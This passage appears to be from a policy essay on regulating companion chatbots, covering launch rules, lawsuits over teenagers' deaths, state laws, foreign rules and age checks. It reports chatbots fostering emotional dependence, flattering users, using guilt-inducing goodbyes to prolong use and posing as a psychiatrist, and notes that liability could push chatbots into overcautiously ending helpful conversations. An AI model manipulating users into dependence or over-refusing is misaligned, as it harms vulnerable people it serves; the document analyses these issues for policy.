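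A launch rule is meant to prevent this by setting the conditions for a launch before anyone sees the test results. After its failed April 2025 update, OpenAI promised that personality problems could block a launch even when an A/B test looked good. Such a promise is more credible if the company writes down the threshold in advance and gives the veto to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on growth.

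Expert testers can be wrong. There are few of them, and they may dislike a manner that millions of people reasonably enjoy. If they are uneasy about a chatbot, the company could therefore delay the launch rather than cancel it, and meanwhile test for the specific fault they suspect.

Gill proposes a stricter rule, "prove then scale", under which companies would have to show that a companion chatbot does no net harm to young people's development before offering it widely. But companies change their models every few months, and an old result may not hold for a new model, so a month-long trial of each version would barely keep up.

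Break reminders are easier to introduce. OpenAI announced them for ChatGPT in August 2025 without any evidence that people take the breaks. The evidence is better for limits that users set themselves, though it comes from phone use rather than chatbots. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some of about 2,000 American phone users a tool to limit their time in each app. The tool cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over 12 weeks, even though they could override the limits.

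Such limits cost an advertising business money directly, though a subscription business may even gain from them.

### Suing over users' deaths

Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm after it has happened. According to the law firm ZwillGen, plaintiffs allege that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement ahead of safety. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She argued that Character.AI's human-like characters had drawn him into a sexual and emotional relationship, and that the company had neither warned families nor kept children out.

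In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. They argued that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through memory, a human-like manner and constant validation, and had rushed its safety testing. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both families argued that the chatbot was a defective product. In American law, the maker of a product can be liable for a dangerous design even if nobody was careless, and claimants often try to show that a safer design was feasible. Speech has much stronger protection against liability. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to rule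 that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

This distinction is easier to apply to some engagement features than to others. A missing age check or a stream of notifications is clearly a design choice. Sycophancy is harder to classify because the training that produces it is a design choice, but the harm comes from what the chatbot says.

Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and others brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the app's design had caused her son's death.

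State governments have since also brought cases. Rijo reports that Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a character that posed as a licensed psychiatrist. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). These cases affect companies' incentives because a state can sue over a practice even when each user has lost very little.

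Private lawsuits can deter a harmful design when the expected damages exceed what the design earns. Suppose a clingier chatbot earns an extra dollar a year from each of 10 million users and leads to two deaths. If each family has a 40% chance of winning $20 million, the expected cost is $16 million and the design loses money. If the chance is 10%, the expected cost is $4 million and the design is profitable. If the design instead makes a million people slightly lonelier, hardly any of them could prove it, so the company keeps the $10 million.

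Families' chances of winning in court depend largely on proving that the chatbot caused the harm, which chat logs alone can't settle. Liability also deters a company less if it couldn't pay a large judgment. Liability can make chatbots too cautious as well. A company afraid of being blamed for a suicide might train its chatbot to give a hotline number and end any conversation about despair, even one that was helping.

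The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Claimants will still have to show that the chatbot was defective and caused the harm.

### What American states require

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states that had laws on companion chatbots by June 2026. The table shows the main laws.

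| Law | Users of any age | Under-18s | Flattery or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot isn't human, if users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminder every three hours; limits on sexual content | Nothing |
| California SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | No new duties, if the company establishes users' ages | Time limits; no simulated romance or claims to feel | Bars disproportionate flattery of children |
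| New York Article 47, in force November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Nothing extra | Nothing |
| New York Article 48, from January 2027 | Nothing | Twelve kinds of banned feature | Bars building emotional dependency in children |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Notice if users might be misled; suicide protocol | Break reminder every three hours; no simulated romance | Bars variable rewards and guilt-inducing goodbyes for children |
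| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Hourly notices; no sexual content | Bars excessive praise and other "manipulative engagement techniques" for children |

For adults, these six laws require a suicide protocol and a notice that the chatbot is an AI. The evidence for the notice is weak. In the experiment on warning labels for sycophantic chatbots, telling people only that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect.

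Legislators considered going further. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have prohibited reward systems that foster addictive engagement, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has no such rule. According to CalMatters (2025), a trade group dropped its opposition after changes to the bill, while child-safety groups withdrew their support because they thought legislators had conceded too much. Fortune (2025) cites an estimate by the advocacy group Tech Oversight California that technology companies and their coalitions spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against that year's AI bills.

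SB 1119, which California's governor signed in September 2026, is much more ambitious. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. By default, it limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and the chatbot's memory of past conversations (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling a child to come back often, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or using flattery "disproportionate to the context".

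The last rule covers praise but not agreement. The sycophantic reply about the plumber took the man's side without lavishly complimenting him. A chatbot could answer a teenager the same way after every quarrel and arguably comply. The law also lets companies train on return visits, though the time limits reduce what they can gain from children that way.

SB 1119 also has gaps. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, but its replacements don't start until July 2027. Because most California laws take effect in January, state law appears to require neither break reminders nor limits on sexual content for minors during the six months in between. Children who sue under the new rules must show actual harm, whereas SB 243 let anyone injured by a violation claim at least $1,000.

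Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. That would exempt Chai, which makes a little over $100 million, and most other companion apps. The exemption spares small firms a heavy cost, but it means auditors will start with general assistants from large companies, even though the smaller apps, which are built for attachment, need the scrutiny more.

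The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, but called it a step in the right direction. OpenAI's support for the bill makes commercial sense because the company had already begun to restrict its teenage users, and a law that imposes similar limits on competitors makes those restrictions less costly.

A law's exemptions determine whether it covers general assistants. California exempts a chatbot only if people use it solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity. New York's Article 47, reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general assistant could argue that this exemption covers its product, even though most of the British adults who had used AI for company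 had used a general-purpose assistant.

New York's newer law may deter companies more through its other remedies than through its fines. The civil penalty is up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). But according to Levy, the attorney general can also seek to have a chatbot shut down and its data destroyed, which is a much greater threat to a company that values conversations as training data.

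Oregon and Washington come closest to regulating the tactics that prolong conversations. Oregon bans chatbots from answering a child's goodbye with simulated distress or loneliness, or otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*). That covers "I exist solely for you", but it doesn't obviously cover "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people longest and annoyed them least in experiments by De Freitas and colleagues. Washington's law may cover it, because it also bars statements designed to discourage breaks.

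Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) bars praise only if it is "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use". A company whose chatbot learned flattery from users' ratings could argue that nobody designed it to flatter.

### Rules elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act applies to both adults and children. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic situation. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI applies from August 2026.

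The prohibition could cover a companion that pressures a desperate user to stay, and fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. But the prohibition requires significant harm, so it probably excludes most sycophancy, which does small harm to many people. The act doesn't mention engagement targets.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers would also have to remind users of any age to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. Children would need a guardian's consent to use emotional companions.

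The draft would thus have protected adults more than any of the American laws. It would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when they found extreme distress or addiction. A company can't do that without analysing people's most private conversations, which is especially worrying where the state can demand the results.

Italy acted against Replika through data protection law. Two years after the order that led Luka to remove erotic role-play, Italy's data protection authority fined the company €5 million, finding that it had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age check. The law let the authority act quickly but did not let it specify how a companion should treat people who are attached to it.

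The US Federal Trade Commission has asked the most direct questions about money. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they profit from engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm to children. The commission used its power to conduct studies, so the inquiry itself carries no penalty. It could still show what these companies measure before a launch, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

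Vecchione and colleagues argue that accountability should cover a chatbot's design and the incentives behind it, not just its responses in a crisis. Dependence builds up over weeks of conversations that each look harmless, so a suicide protocol never detects it. Their argument supports rules on goodbyes and notifications more than it supports notices every three hours. It isn't evidence that such rules would work, and no state's rules have been in force long enough to tell.

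### Who has to prove their age?

Laws that protect only children depend on companies knowing which users are children. SB 243's duties to minors apply only when a company knows a user's age, so companies have a reason not to find out. Oregon partly closes this loophole by including users whom a company has reason to believe are minors. That may push companies to infer age from what people write and make mistakes, as OpenAI already has when estimating users' ages.

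New York tries to limit the privacy risk of age checks. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that doesn't require a government document, and must delete the age data afterwards. Deletion reduces the damage from a later leak, but people who fear being identified still have to trust companies to delete the data.

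SB 1119 relies first on an age bracket that the user's phone or computer sends to the app. With this method, the chatbot company never sees a passport, but the bracket is only as reliable as the age someone entered when setting up the device.

A company can also avoid checking ages in California by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Unless the company actually knew a user was an adult, that user would get two hours a day with a chatbot that doesn't remember them. Someone who only wants recipes would give up little to stay anonymous, but the limits would effectively ban a housebound person from talking to a companion all evening.

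### Where people go instead

Strict rules may push people to services that ignore them. The best evidence comes from American states that introduced age checks for pornographic sites. Lang and colleagues (2025) found that internet searches there for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%. We can't tell from searches how many people switched sites, and some may have stopped looking for pornography, but many clearly looked for a way round the rules.

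Users of companion chatbots would have plenty of alternatives. Rijo reports that the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io counted 4,346 companion apps, 60% of which had store ratings that made them accessible to minors. More than 1,000 of those on Apple's store were rated for ages four and up. A regulator can easily fine OpenAI, but it will struggle to find the maker of a girlfriend app like one Rijo mentions, which carries the internal identifier of a QR-code scanner. App stores could remove such apps more easily than regulators could sue their makers.

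Gill objects that some teenagers have only a chatbot to talk to, and a ban can take it away. In a British survey that Gill cites, a quarter of vulnerable children said they used chatbots because they had nobody else to talk to, compared with 9% of all children. Age is also a crude measure of risk, since people often become more vulnerable just after they turn 18 and leave home. Gill's objection is strong against excluding teenagers altogether, but much weaker against rules like Oregon's, which let teenagers keep using chatbots and forbid the chatbots to plead with them.

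### Adults who don't want protecting

Measures for adults can annoy many people to help a few. If 1,000 people receive a break reminder and 20 needed it, the other 980 have been interrupted unnecessarily, some in the middle of a story they are enjoying. Interruptions like this lose a company goodwill, as Meta found with its preachy characters and OpenAI with the cooler manner of GPT-5. Some of the people who complained may also have been right, since an adult who wants comfort after a funeral doesn't need a list of other points of view.

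User-set limits avoid most of this annoyance because they interrupt only the people who want them. But someone who doesn't notice a problem won't set a limit. A company could partly make up for this by asking every heavy user once, on an ordinary afternoon, how much time they would like to spend with the chatbot, and reminding them of their answer when they go well past it.
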